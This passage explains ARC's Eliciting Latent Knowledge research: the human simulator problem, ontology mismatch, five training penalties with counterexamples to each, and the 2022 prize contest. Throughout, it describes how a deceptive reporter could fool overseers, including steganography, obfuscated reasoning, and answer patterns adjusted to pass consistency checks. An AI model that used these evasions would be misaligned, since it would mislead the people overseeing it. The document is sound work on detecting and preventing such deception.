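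If the search works, it finds the best net that the budget allows, which removes the advantage that gradient descent had over science. Ideally, the winning change would add some nodes about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the second term rewards only good forecasts of footage, and a net without the "diamond" and "robber" nodes might forecast better. People would presumably find such a net implausible, but the penalty for that is fixed, while the net's advantage in forecasting grows with every video. If the penalty is 1,000 points and the net gains a hundredth of a point per video, it scores higher overall once there are more than 100,000 videos. The search might also keep a node called "diamond" but change what it stands for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

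People who adopted this net could forecast the footage very well, but they had no obvious way to use it to label whether the diamond was in the vault. This problem is ontology mismatch, and ARC's search for better data ended there. ARC's researchers had described the difficulty in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, in which an AI's own model may have no concept of a tree, so the AI has to translate before it can talk about one. They worried that the simplest way to translate might be the human simulator's, which goes through the video.

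Christiano and colleagues called the narrower problem "ontology identification". It assumes that the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the difficulty is finding that correspondence. They did not know whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK. Much of the rest could come from predictors that do further learning or goal-directed reasoning of their own.

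### Kinds of mismatch

In the textbook case, people and the AI use different physics. People might think in terms of solid bodies and simple fluids while the AI represents atoms and empty space, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI uses string theory. Christiano and colleagues found such cases useful as simplified examples but did not think them very likely. They also expected these cases to be comparatively easy, because scientists are good at working out how small structures make up larger ones and so might keep pace with gradient descent here, and because a suitable penalty might select the right translation.

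An AI could also work at a higher level than people do. It might make long-range predictions using unfamiliar principles of sociology that don't refer to what any individual wants or believes. It should still predict what individuals will say, since it observes their words, and someone could in theory translate its principles into claims about particular people. But training might more easily produce a reporter that skips this translation and predicts what a human questioner would believe.

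The researchers worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither smaller parts of familiar things nor larger patterns made from them. The AI's general rules for thinking might be tangled up with its beliefs about particular objects, or it might reason from a great many correlations without grouping them into levels. The researchers pointed to large language models, where people could recognize some of the internal structure but little of the rest. They thought these models might use mostly human concepts that nobody had located yet. They also thought some of the models' thinking might have no short explanation, and that models might get harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. In 2021 this was a guess based on how little anyone could explain, and later experiments provide more direct evidence.

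People's own concepts can also be wrong. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever actually causes such outbreaks. If someone used the guest list to poison them all, the AI should not blame miasma, although the overseers might. The researchers would not have accepted this as a counterexample to a training method, because the idea of miasma is too vague to settle many questions.

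### The Game of Life

To make the argument precise, ARC worked through it in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. In ARC's example, this grid is the whole world, and the people in it observe only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000.

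The predictor has learned the true rules, and its variables are the states of the cells at each step. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid. When it receives the counts, it discards the histories that don't fit them and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. It then uses the remaining histories to forecast later counts.

People think in terms of objects, each with a type, a place and a time. They have names for five familiar types and put anything confusing into one of two catch-all categories.

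| Human category | Live cells | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
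| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

The predictor has no variable for any of these. Each familiar type is a particular pattern of cells, so the translation is a list of patterns. D is the "glider", a well-known pattern in the Game of Life. With x increasing to the right and y downwards, one form has live cells at (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Four steps later, the same shape appears one cell to the right and one cell down. A glider at (4, 10) at step 30 will therefore be at (5, 11) at step 34, unless other live cells interfere.

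Asked how likely it is that an object is at some place and time, the direct translator looks up the object's pattern and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that contain it there:

Σ_c P(c) × [c contains the pattern at that place and time].

Here c runs over the histories that the predictor has kept, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The human simulator takes only the counts from each history and works out what a person would conclude from them:

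Σ_c P(c) × P_H(the object is at that place and time | the counts in c).

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a draft that ARC's report replaced, describes a case where the direct translator and the human simulator disagree. The people in this case divide the world into gliders, "still life", which never changes, and "soup", which changes chaotically. They build a thick wall of still life to protect an important glider. An adversary then turns part of the wall into soup that keeps its own cell count steady. Suppose the predictor gives 90% probability to histories with soup in the wall and 10% to histories where the wall is intact. The cell counts are the same in all of these histories, and a person who saw the counts would be 99% sure that the wall was intact. The human simulator therefore gives a 99% chance that the wall is intact, while the direct translator, which can check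 whether the cells are changing, gives 10%.

Every familiar object in this world has an exact counterpart in the predictor's variables, so the existence claim is true, but the simplicity claim is less secure. Christiano and colleagues considered much larger objects. The direct translator has to store each pattern cell by cell, so its length and the time it needs to check for a match both grow in proportion to the number of cells. They argued that the rules for how people expect the objects to behave would grow more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the direct translator could be both longer and slower than the human simulator. This assumes that the patterns have no shorter description, which would not hold for a large object built from many copies of a small one.

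### Recognizing the right translation

A good translation might still be easy to recognize. Christiano and colleagues imagined aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and the program that turns the result into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code, but people could compare the running simulation with familiar scenes in the video and might match the two within a few years. Once they found the true correspondence, it might be obviously correct. If so, developers might be able to use people's ability to recognize a correct translation to define a loss function for training the reporter.

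ARC wanted to describe how people would recognize the right answer, for any Bayes net or other model that a breaker might choose, rather than hope they would know it when they saw it. Nobody would have time to carry out this procedure during training, but ARC wanted to be convinced that a team of people with AI assistants could do it eventually. Without it, the team would label the cases it understood and search for a reporter that fitted them, which could again produce a human simulator.

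A correct translation can fail the most obvious test, which is whether the translated story makes sense to people. The Game of Life draft gives the example of a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. The people in the example have never heard of a glider gun and think that soup occasionally emits a glider by chance. If they were honestly told that a billion gliders were about to come out of the soup, they would think it practically impossible.

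Another test is whether the translation respects how both models change over time. De Blanc used a version of this test for his corridor. If F translates the predictor's states into human ones, predicting then translating should give about the same result as translating then predicting. But the draft notes that a useless translation can also pass. If F turns every state into an empty grid, the two results always match, because an empty grid stays empty.

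Taking observations into account rules out the empty grid, since people who see something know that the world isn't empty, but it doesn't rule out the human simulator's mistake. Christiano and colleagues considered a world in state X whose sensors have been altered so that people think it is in state Y. Translating X as Y reproduces exactly what people expect to happen, so a test based on de Blanc's method scores it higher than the correct translation.

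*Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, Viteri's later proposal to learn F by matching predictions, gives an even simpler case. Suppose both models have only two states, "diamond" and "no diamond". Matching their structure can't distinguish the right translation from one that swaps the two. Viteri assumed that realistic models have so many connections between states that exact ties like this won't occur. That may deal with accidental symmetries, but deliberate tampering can still produce a close match.

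Christiano returned to the Game of Life in ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022). This time, scientists have two sensors 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and notice that the second often fires 100 steps after the first. They suspect that something travels between the sensors, and they train a model that reproduces the pattern. If they traced why the model does so, they could probably work out that the moving object is a glider, a particular arrangement of five cells. Christiano pointed out that this story depends on people understanding the model, and that it isn't clear they could do the same with a network of trillions of parameters. He wanted a precise and fully automatic way to turn the explanation into a test for gliders in new cases.

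## 2021 to 2022: penalties on dishonest reporters and the prize contest

Since better labels had not ruled out every bad reporter, Christiano and colleagues turned from a reporter's answers to how it computes them. They looked for something only the human simulator has to do, so that training could penalize it.

Training with such a penalty, or regularizer, minimizes

L(R) + λP(R).

L(R) measures how badly reporter R does on the labelled questions, P(R) is the penalty, and the positive number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The researchers were still assuming perfect labels, so L is zero for both the honest and the dishonest reporter. If training finds the minimum of L(R) + λP(R), it selects whichever reporter has the smaller penalty. The researchers tried five penalties, and the breaker had a reply to each, although the researchers thought some of the replies were weak.

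### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain the whole human Bayes net, a procedure for inference in it, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. The direct translator only needs definitions that compute each human concept from the predictor's variables. It can leave out how the concepts affect one another, because the predictor has already computed what will happen. These definitions might well be shorter than a model of everything people believe, so the first penalty is on the reporter's complexity. In the simplest version, the penalty P is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters.

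The builder can widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether a diamond is in the room. The direct translator then needs only one definition, while the human simulator still needs most of the human model to answer well. Even one trustworthy reporter of this kind would be valuable, because developers could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. Let h be the size of the human model and n the size of the predictor. In notation that Christiano and colleagues did not use, the penalty favours the direct translator only if

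D(h, n) < S(h),

where D is the cost of the direct translator and S is the cost of the human simulator. S stays the same however large the predictor gets, but D can grow. Suppose the human simulator needs a million parameters and the direct translator needs one for every 1,000 nodes in the predictor. With 100 million nodes, the direct translator needs 100,000 parameters and wins easily. With more than a billion nodes, it loses.

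The researchers' example is a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor describes the room in terms of solid objects, the definition of a person might be fairly short. The definition gets longer if the predictor uses molecules, and even longer with atoms or fields. They conceded that this example wasn't very realistic and that the definition couldn't keep growing forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. But the breaker only needs D to exceed S. They thought that other kinds of ontology mismatch could also make translation complicated, and that translating from the neural networks of 2021 might already be complex.

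Even an enormous predictor could have a diamond neuron, so a predictor's size alone does not make D large. The counterexample therefore needs a predictor for which the simplicity claim is false, and ARC had not shown that training would produce one.

### Computation time

The second penalty is on the time a reporter takes to answer. The human simulator does inference in the entire human net even for a simple question, whereas the direct translator might just look up the answer.

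At first this seems to fail for the same reason, because almost any question might require the direct translator to read a great many of the predictor's 10¹³ nodes, which is slow even if it does very little with each. But the human simulator's computation time may not stay fixed. The breaker's improved version does the best inference it can, and some inferences take an enormous amount of time. The direct translator can instead reuse the results of inference the predictor has already done. Larger predictors may solve harder problems, and the direct translator would then save more work.

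The breaker can reply that the training questions might not require any hard inference. The human simulator only has to solve the problems that the direct translator gets right, and both might fail on a problem as hard as recovering an encrypted message.

For this penalty to work, developers would need questions that the predictor has effectively answered already but that the human simulator would take a long time to work out. They would also have to ensure that the human simulator had no shortcut faster than translation. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to build such a dataset, but they could not rule it out, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They would also have settled for partial success, in which even the fastest dishonest reporter had to translate honestly as one of its steps, because developers might then be able to extract that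 step and use it on its own.

### Dependence on downstream variables

The human simulator needs the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last, but the direct translator needs only the nodes for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. The third penalty counts all the computation the predictor did to produce the activations a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If the penalty left out the reporter's own computation, a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and repeating the rest of the work itself.

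Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips a few hours later. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator cannot give that answer until the predictor has predicted the rip, because a viewer would realize what had happened only when the screen ripped.

The breaker replies with a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Suppose a reporter is penalized 1 unit for each step of the predictor's computation that it uses. The predictor works out the tampering at step 20 and the theft at step 60, and it finishes the footage at step 100. The direct translator's penalty is 60, and the penalty for a human simulator that waits for the footage is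 100. But the predictor's computation already implies by step 20 that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter that stops there and answers "safe" has a penalty of only 20.

When each further step of computation is penalised, a reporter benefits from looking for an argument that lets it stop early. An honest reporter answers "safe" only when it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room. The breaker's dishonest reporter also answers "safe" when it finds an argument that people will *believe* the diamond is in the room. In training, what people confidently believe is true, so both reporters answer correctly. The dishonest one has more ways to stop early, and if these ever save it time in training, the penalty favours it.

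### Working with many predictors

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether node 38 and node 187 have the same value, and it would produce nonsense if attached to a predictor that used those nodes for other things. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. The fourth penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers.

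Christiano and colleagues justified this penalty by noting that the direct translator's parameters also describe the predictor. Someone who knows how to translate a predictor's variables into human concepts already knows a good deal about the predictor. Developers could add the bits needed to describe the reporter to the further bits needed to pick out the predictor from all the predictors that reporter works with. The number of further bits is the penalty, if the logarithm is to base 2. The direct translator might have the smaller total even if it takes more bits to describe than the human simulator.

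A bad reporter can get the best possible score on the penalty alone by storing a copy of the intended predictor. Before each answer, it compares a randomly chosen part of the predictor with the copy. If they match, it behaves as a human simulator, and otherwise it answers at random. This reporter works with only one predictor, and storing the copy takes extra bits. The table uses invented numbers and assumes a human simulator that takes 100 bits before it stores anything.

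| Predictor | Reporter | Bits for the reporter | Further bits for the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex (1,000 bits) | Direct translator | 300 | 750 | 1,050 |
| Complex (1,000 bits) | Human simulator with a copy | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Simple (50 bits) | Direct translator | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Simple (50 bits) | Human simulator with a copy | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The penalty works for the complex predictor but fails for the simple one. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that takes few bits to describe but has very many nodes, so that translating from it is still complicated. A predictor that simulates physics could be like this, because the same short laws apply to every atom.

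The researchers were less sure of this counterexample than of the one against complexity. A good predictor must also describe how things start out, including the people in the room, so it must contain everything it knows about human psychology. That might make a simple predictor impossible. They doubted that this would make the penalty work, because both reporters describe how people answer questions, so both would help equally with that part of the predictor. But they did not consider the question completely settled.

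### Inconsistent answers across inputs

The fifth penalty compares a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose the SmartVault takes nearly the same actions in two cases, and the tampering is obvious to a viewer in only one. The human simulator reports tampering in that case and reports no tampering in the other. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but someone who saw both might become suspicious.

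An appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a subtler sign of a human simulator. A thief will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. On typical inputs, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some of its action sequences have a feature, X, such as reading the same location in the computer's memory over and over. This can corrupt nearby memory and is the first step in an attack on the camera. The predictor models this, so it gives tampering a 49% chance when X is present. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still give tampering a 1% chance.

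When X is present, the predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while people give it only about 2%. The next table applies these probabilities to 10,000 inputs with feature X. Some results are rounded.

| | What people expect | Human simulator's answers | Direct translator's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond looks safe | 199 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Camera tampered with | 100 | 2,500 | 4,900 |
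| Diamond really safe | 100 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Both tampered with and safe | 1 | 25 | 49 |
| Both, if the two were independent | 1 | 625 | 49 |

The human simulator gets its footage from the predictor, so it has to explain 5,000 cases in which the diamond looks safe. It explains them as a person would, by tampering in half the cases and by real safety in the other half, with both in about 1 case in 200. This multiplies each of the numbers people expected by about 25. If tampering and safety were independent, making each of them 25 times as common would make them coincide 625 times as often. In the human simulator's answers, they coincide only 25 times as often. It reports both in about 0.25% of the inputs, when independence would give about 6%. (Christiano and colleagues printed 0.5% for the first figure, but their own method gives half of that, and the contrast remains.)

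The direct translator's answers do not have this strange pattern. The real events might not be independent, for instance if the SmartVault had the resources to do only one of the two things, but the human simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the direct translator's. If a feature instead made people expect the diamond to look safe more often than the predictor does, the human simulator's answers would be positively correlated. Developers would have to check which way people were wrong before penalizing the corresponding kind of correlation.

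A bad reporter can change its answers to hide the pattern. Of the 5,000 inputs where the diamond looks safe, it could report both tampering and safety in 860, tampering alone in 2,070 and safety alone in 2,070. It would then report tampering and safety each in about 29% of the 10,000 inputs and both together in about 8.6%, as expected if the two were independent. Its answers would still fit the footage, because it would report tampering, safety or both whenever the diamond looks safe. But it would report that the diamond is safe in about 2,930 cases, when this is true in only 100.

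To do this in general, the reporter would search for features that make its answers suspicious and correct each correlation in turn. Finding out which way people are wrong about each feature seems to require running the huge predictor on several inputs. The breaker suggests using a much smaller model instead. If the human net has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, there might be an intermediate model of size 2N that already corrects some of people's worst mistakes. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, 1,000 runs of the intermediate model take 2,000N, far less than one run of the predictor.

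This was one family of checks, and the researchers had only a general reason to think that others would fail too. In practice, people can't determine the truth from consistency alone. They also need other grounds for choosing among consistent stories, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. So there is probably a false story that would pass any given set of checks, but a reporter might need a very long time to find it.

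Results about interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover, give some reason for hope about consistency checks. The checker can verify many more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, because neither knows what the other has been asked. A reporter is in a similar position if it answers questions about one situation without knowing which others people will compare it with. Christiano and colleagues admitted that their case against consistency checks was "very far from watertight".

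### What the five penalties left open

ARC's researchers had first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that favored the direct translator over the human simulator. After working on these penalties, they thought several techniques could do this in the simplest cases. They no longer knew whether the problem had one fundamental obstacle or many technical ones, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution was possible in the worst case.

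One idea was to make the direct translator shorter. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, the reporter might be able to store a few facts about diamonds instead of the exact arrangement of quarks that makes one, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle. It could then search for an arrangement that fits everything else people know about diamonds. But the search also has to exclude the human simulator, which is very good at fitting what people know. The researchers did not know whether any short description would exclude it.

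They also considered what they would do if given a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters on different data and with different combinations of penalties, and treat an action as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that has learned to imitate people is likely to err by being too reassuring, so it makes sense to act on a minority's warning about a problem people would have missed. This reasoning would fail if developers rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. It also requires at least one reporter to detect the tampering.

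### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new training strategies. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample they had listed, so that the breaker had to find a new one. The judges admitted that their standards had varied and that many decisions were close. They also found that most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered.

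One group of proposals used the fact that two situations can produce identical footage. If the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, the direct translator gives different answers, while the human simulator gives the same answer in both. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a human simulator can use the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers. If a person would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the simulator can answer "no" in a random tenth of such cases, so that its answers vary independently of what happened to the diamond.

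A larger group tried to reward *useful* variation. Developers would give the reporter's answers to a second AI and reward the reporter if the answers helped that AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The breaker first replied that the reporter could use steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. For example, it could send one bit by choosing between two phrasings of the same answer. Entrants responded by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring these answers to be consistent with one another.

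The reporter could then hide its message in answers that nothing else constrains. With 40 yes-or-no questions about the dark side of the moon, it could send 40 bits whatever the truth was. Developers could drop questions about the moon, but when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts unsettled, including whether tampering took place. The Alignment Research Center was not certain that a reporter could hide a message this way efficiently while passing the consistency checks. It treated the counterexample as a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make that assumption.

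Several entrants limited what the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses which activations to read, the careful thief defeats this approach too, because predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than determining what is true. If developers choose a fixed set for each question, the direct translator may not find the information it needs. For example, a predictor might keep a list of sentences in some internal language, and the location of each sentence might depend on the order in which the predictor detected things.

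Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state until it contained enough to answer people's questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. The breaker replied with a compressor that works out what people would believe and stores only that. Such a compressor seems to rule out honest answers, but the most straightforward version would have to list every possible world, and the judges did not know whether a practical version existed. They expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

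The AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposed testing a reporter by changing the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that switched one of the reporter's answers from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". They would then rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation and check whether the reporter's other answers changed sensibly, for example to say that the pedestal was empty. The breaker's reporter checks one particular place in the predictor for a signal. The smallest change is then to write a coded message there, which makes the reporter answer as a person would if they believed the diamond was gone.

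Some people returned to the search for better labels and suggested training on the judgments of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), in the hope that the reporter would learn to tell the truth. It could instead learn to imitate some later evaluator H(M), more careful than any in training but still possible to fool. Others wanted to train the reporter in simulations, where developers know what happened. The Alignment Research Center doubted that anyone could build enough simulations that were close enough to the real world. Developers might eventually train neural networks as simulators, but they would then have to find out what was happening inside those networks.

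### The obfuscated human simulator

Since the human simulator has to reason as people do, some entrants tried to detect this reasoning inside it. They could train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if the second model did well. They could also measure how much the reporter had to change to predict people well, or compare its structure with that of a model known to predict people. An honest reporter also gives the answers people expect in training, so the test would need to use other behaviour, such as how people answer when they are unsure.

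The breaker replied with a human simulator whose workings are deliberately scrambled. For any program, there is a more complicated one that gives the same outputs but is harder to adapt to another purpose. The extreme case is a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center noted that many people thought this technique was possible, and that it would let an observer do almost nothing with the reporter's code except run it. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the contest proposals.

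Scrambling adds to the human simulator's cost, but the added cost depends on the size of the human simulator and not on the size of the predictor. If O is the cost of scrambling, the direct translator now wins only if

D(h, n) < S(h) + O.

This is easier to satisfy than the original inequality, but it still fails if D is large enough. If S is 100, O is 50 and D is 300, the scrambled human simulator totals 150, half the direct translator's 300. Unscrambling it might be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, in which case access to the reporter's activations wouldn't help the second model. The test would then find no sign of human reasoning in either reporter.

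Two proposals to strengthen ARC's fourth penalty failed for the same reason. They would have penalized any reporter that someone could easily *modify* to work with many predictors. This would have caught an ordinary human simulator that stored a copy of its intended predictor, but not a scrambled version, which would be too hard to modify.

ARC's argument does not show that gradient descent would find a scrambled human simulator, and exactly the right kind of scrambling may be very unlikely to arise by accident. But a penalty on recognizable human reasoning also rewards any change that makes the reasoning harder to recognize, so training could move towards that scrambling step by step. Failing to find a human simulator in a network is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there, especially if developers trained the network to pass the search.

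### Changing the predictor

Most of the proposals left the predictor unchanged and tried to train a better reporter for it. The alternative is to train a predictor that is easier to report on, most directly by scoring it partly on how well people can understand it. A predictor with recognizable neurons for diamonds, robbers and cameras would then score higher than one whose neurons nobody could interpret.

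If training the reporter takes a tenth of the resources needed to train the predictor, doubling the reporter's requirement adds only a tenth of the predictor's. But limiting the predictor to human concepts could make it need far more resources to train, or leave it unable to match the forecasts of an unrestricted predictor. ARC required solutions to be competitive, which ruled out such a loss. Someone willing to use weaker predictors, or able to persuade competitors to do the same, might reasonably accept the limit.

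One contest proposal tried to make human concepts useful to the predictor. Partway through its work, the predictor would describe the situation to an assistant AI that reasons with the human model of the world. The assistant would draw further conclusions, which the predictor would translate back and use in its forecast. An honest description could save the predictor some work, whereas a human simulator would get little benefit because it would already have done the assistant's reasoning to produce the description.

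But the predictor might save even more computation with a false description. Suppose it needs the result of a long calculation. It could describe a room where a computer in the corner is running this calculation, and say that what happens next depends on the output. The assistant would work out the output to predict what happens next. The predictor uses human concepts and gets real help from them, but the room it describes has almost nothing to do with the SmartVault. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that the predictor can get useful work out of the assistant with false descriptions as well as true ones.

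Sam Marks, another prizewinner, suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In a series of thefts, for example, a fake screen might go up in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine thefts but is too slow to catch it in the tenth. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about them, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

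For this to work, similar situations must produce similar activations in the predictor. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding "not" changes its activations only slightly but can describe a very different situation, so the direct translator's answers would also change sharply. Developers could try to train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but the judges did not know whether one always exists. Even in an ordinary physical system, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere completely different a few seconds later.

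Three further entries proposed training a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter. For a weak enough predictor, honest translation may be the simplest way to answer. Developers would then penalize only the difference between each reporter and the next, hoping that updating an honest reporter would always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that learns to be honest early in training will stay honest because each later change is small.

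The breaker replied that a predictor can acquire an entirely new method of prediction. In the Game of Life, a predictor might track individual cells or gliders, with no useful stage in between. It could begin with one method, add the other and gradually give it more weight. Its forecasts would change smoothly, but an honest reporter would need a new set of definitions as soon as the second method appeared. If those definitions took more parameters than a model of people, the update that added the fewest parameters would be to keep translating the old method honestly and use a human simulator for the new one.

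Training a predictor to be understandable could still leave developers with the wrong readout. If training rewards neurons that people recognize, the predictor could include a neuron that outputs 1 for diamonds and do its real forecasting elsewhere. Requiring the neuron to contribute to the forecast would not solve the problem of choosing the right one, because a neuron for what people will believe about the diamond can contribute too.

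## Why the report did not assume readable representations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for neurons like these in trained networks. If they succeeded with the SmartVault's predictor, they could read off whether the diamond was in the vault without training a reporter. In an appendix on related work, Christiano and colleagues considered interpretability and the training of reporters extremely closely related. They thought both faced the same core questions of how complicated interpretations of a network need to become and how to decide which ones are correct.

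Christiano and colleagues thought both questions were fairly easy when a single neuron represents the fact. Researchers could look through the neurons by hand, or developers could train a reporter with a penalty that makes it read as few neurons as possible. Either search might instead find a neuron that represents whether a *person* thinks the diamond is there, but they suggested that its relationships to other neurons might rule it out.

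They gave no example, but suppose the predictor also forecasts the owner's phone calls and the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Researchers switch off one neuron at a time and rerun the later parts of the predictor. Without the diamond neuron, the predictor should forecast that the scale will read zero. Without the belief neuron, it should forecast a call to the police. This test works because researchers already know which outputs stand for the scale and the phone.

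Interpreting a neuron is harder when the neighbouring neurons also need interpreting. A predictor that models people in detail might have one neuron for a thief being in the vault and another for people *believing* that a thief is there, with similar pairs for everything else in the building. People's beliefs about diamonds and thieves are related in much the same way as real diamonds and thieves are, so the two sets of neurons could have similar relationships among themselves. Researchers would have to work out which set described the building.

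ARC considered cases hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, and hardest when that function is more complicated than the whole predictor.

### What counts as knowing

Even in these cases, the breaker has to argue that the predictor knows where the diamond is. Besides a clear question, a clearly wrong answer and a feature of the computation that tracks the fact, Christiano and colleagues listed two conditions that connect the fact to the forecast. Suppose a reporter gives answer A, "the diamond is in the vault", when the better answer is A′, "the diamond is gone". If Z is the fact about where the diamond is, the conditions are:

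- Z matters to the predictor's task, so the best forecast would have been very different if Z had been different.
- In this particular case, the forecast does much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would in a counterfactual where A was the better answer. It does so because of the feature that tracks Z.

The last condition can be hard to apply. Suppose a thief's fake screen makes the picture flicker briefly, and the predictor forecasts the flicker. The forecast does well because the theft happened, and would do worse on a night when nobody came. But a more careful thief might leave footage identical to that of a quiet night. The forecast would then do equally well whether or not the theft happened, though it would do much worse if the screen fell down and the camera recorded the theft. Christiano and colleagues referred only to "some kind of counterfactual" and did not choose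 between such comparisons. They were not offering necessary conditions for knowledge, and did not expect to have a formal definition of the problem until someone had solved it.

ARC therefore left it to the breaker to show, in each counterexample, that something in the model's computation tracks the fact (the existence claim). ARC could then grant this claim in every case it argued about without claiming that it holds for all capable models.

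The word "feature" is very broad here. If the predictor's activations still contain the information in its inputs, then some function of the activations will correlate with almost any fact that those inputs determine, because the function can compute the fact from that information. ARC excluded such functions by requiring that the correlation help the predictor make its forecasts, which a function that researchers add afterwards cannot do.

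Even if a predictor tracks a fact, people can read it only if it can be expressed in human terms. Christiano and colleagues offered an intuition for why this should be possible. The predictor and the person both forecast well, presumably because each one's variables correspond to something real. Honest translation would then map the predictor's variables to the real things they correspond to, and map those things to the person's variables. But nobody has a neutral description of reality to link the two steps, and some human variables correspond to nothing real, like the ghosts in Wentworth's example.

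This is why the researchers admitted they had no precise reason to expect the translating functions to exist. They could postpone the problem by using test cases such as the Game of Life, where the right translation is clear. If they solved those, they planned to look for cases where it was unclear what the reporter should do.

### Complicated readouts

In the hard cases, Christiano and colleagues wrote, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that interpretability researchers are looking for. A rough calculation, which is not ARC's, shows how complicated readouts make this easier. Suppose each readout is a program of L bits, so there are 2^L of them, and people have labelled n cases. If each wrong readout has an even chance of matching each label by luck, the expected number that match every label is about

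2^L × 2^(−n) = 2^(L−n).

With 1,000 labelled videos and programs of 100 bits, the expected number of wrong programs that fit every label by chance is 2^(−900), practically zero. If the right readout takes 5,000 bits, researchers have to consider programs of that length, and about 2^4000 wrong ones will fit every label. Collecting more labels would rule out these programs, but not the belief neuron, which would match the new labels too.

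Researchers can also test whether an interpretation correctly predicts what happens when they interfere with the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies one such test, based on causal abstraction. Researchers first propose an algorithm the network might be carrying out. They then choose a reversible map, φ, that converts each layer's activations into new variables, and assign some of these variables to each step of the algorithm.

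To test the interpretation, they run the network on two inputs. They take the variables for one step from the second run, put them into the first run, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. The test succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The proportion of successes measures how well the interpretation fits.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm. They assume, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any output. In experiments, they got a perfect score even from language models with random parameters. The task was to identify indirect objects, for example by completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John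 gave a drink to" with "Mary". A random network has learned no method for doing this, so the structure found in the test must have come from φ.

This result supports ARC's worry, but it covers only one kind of test, in which φ is unrestricted. The problem does not arise if φ must be linear. Sutter and colleagues also found that as a language model trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the map's complexity seems to reveal something about the network. But they knew of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Requiring φ to be linear assumes that networks store information linearly, and ARC declined to assume a representation hypothesis of that kind.

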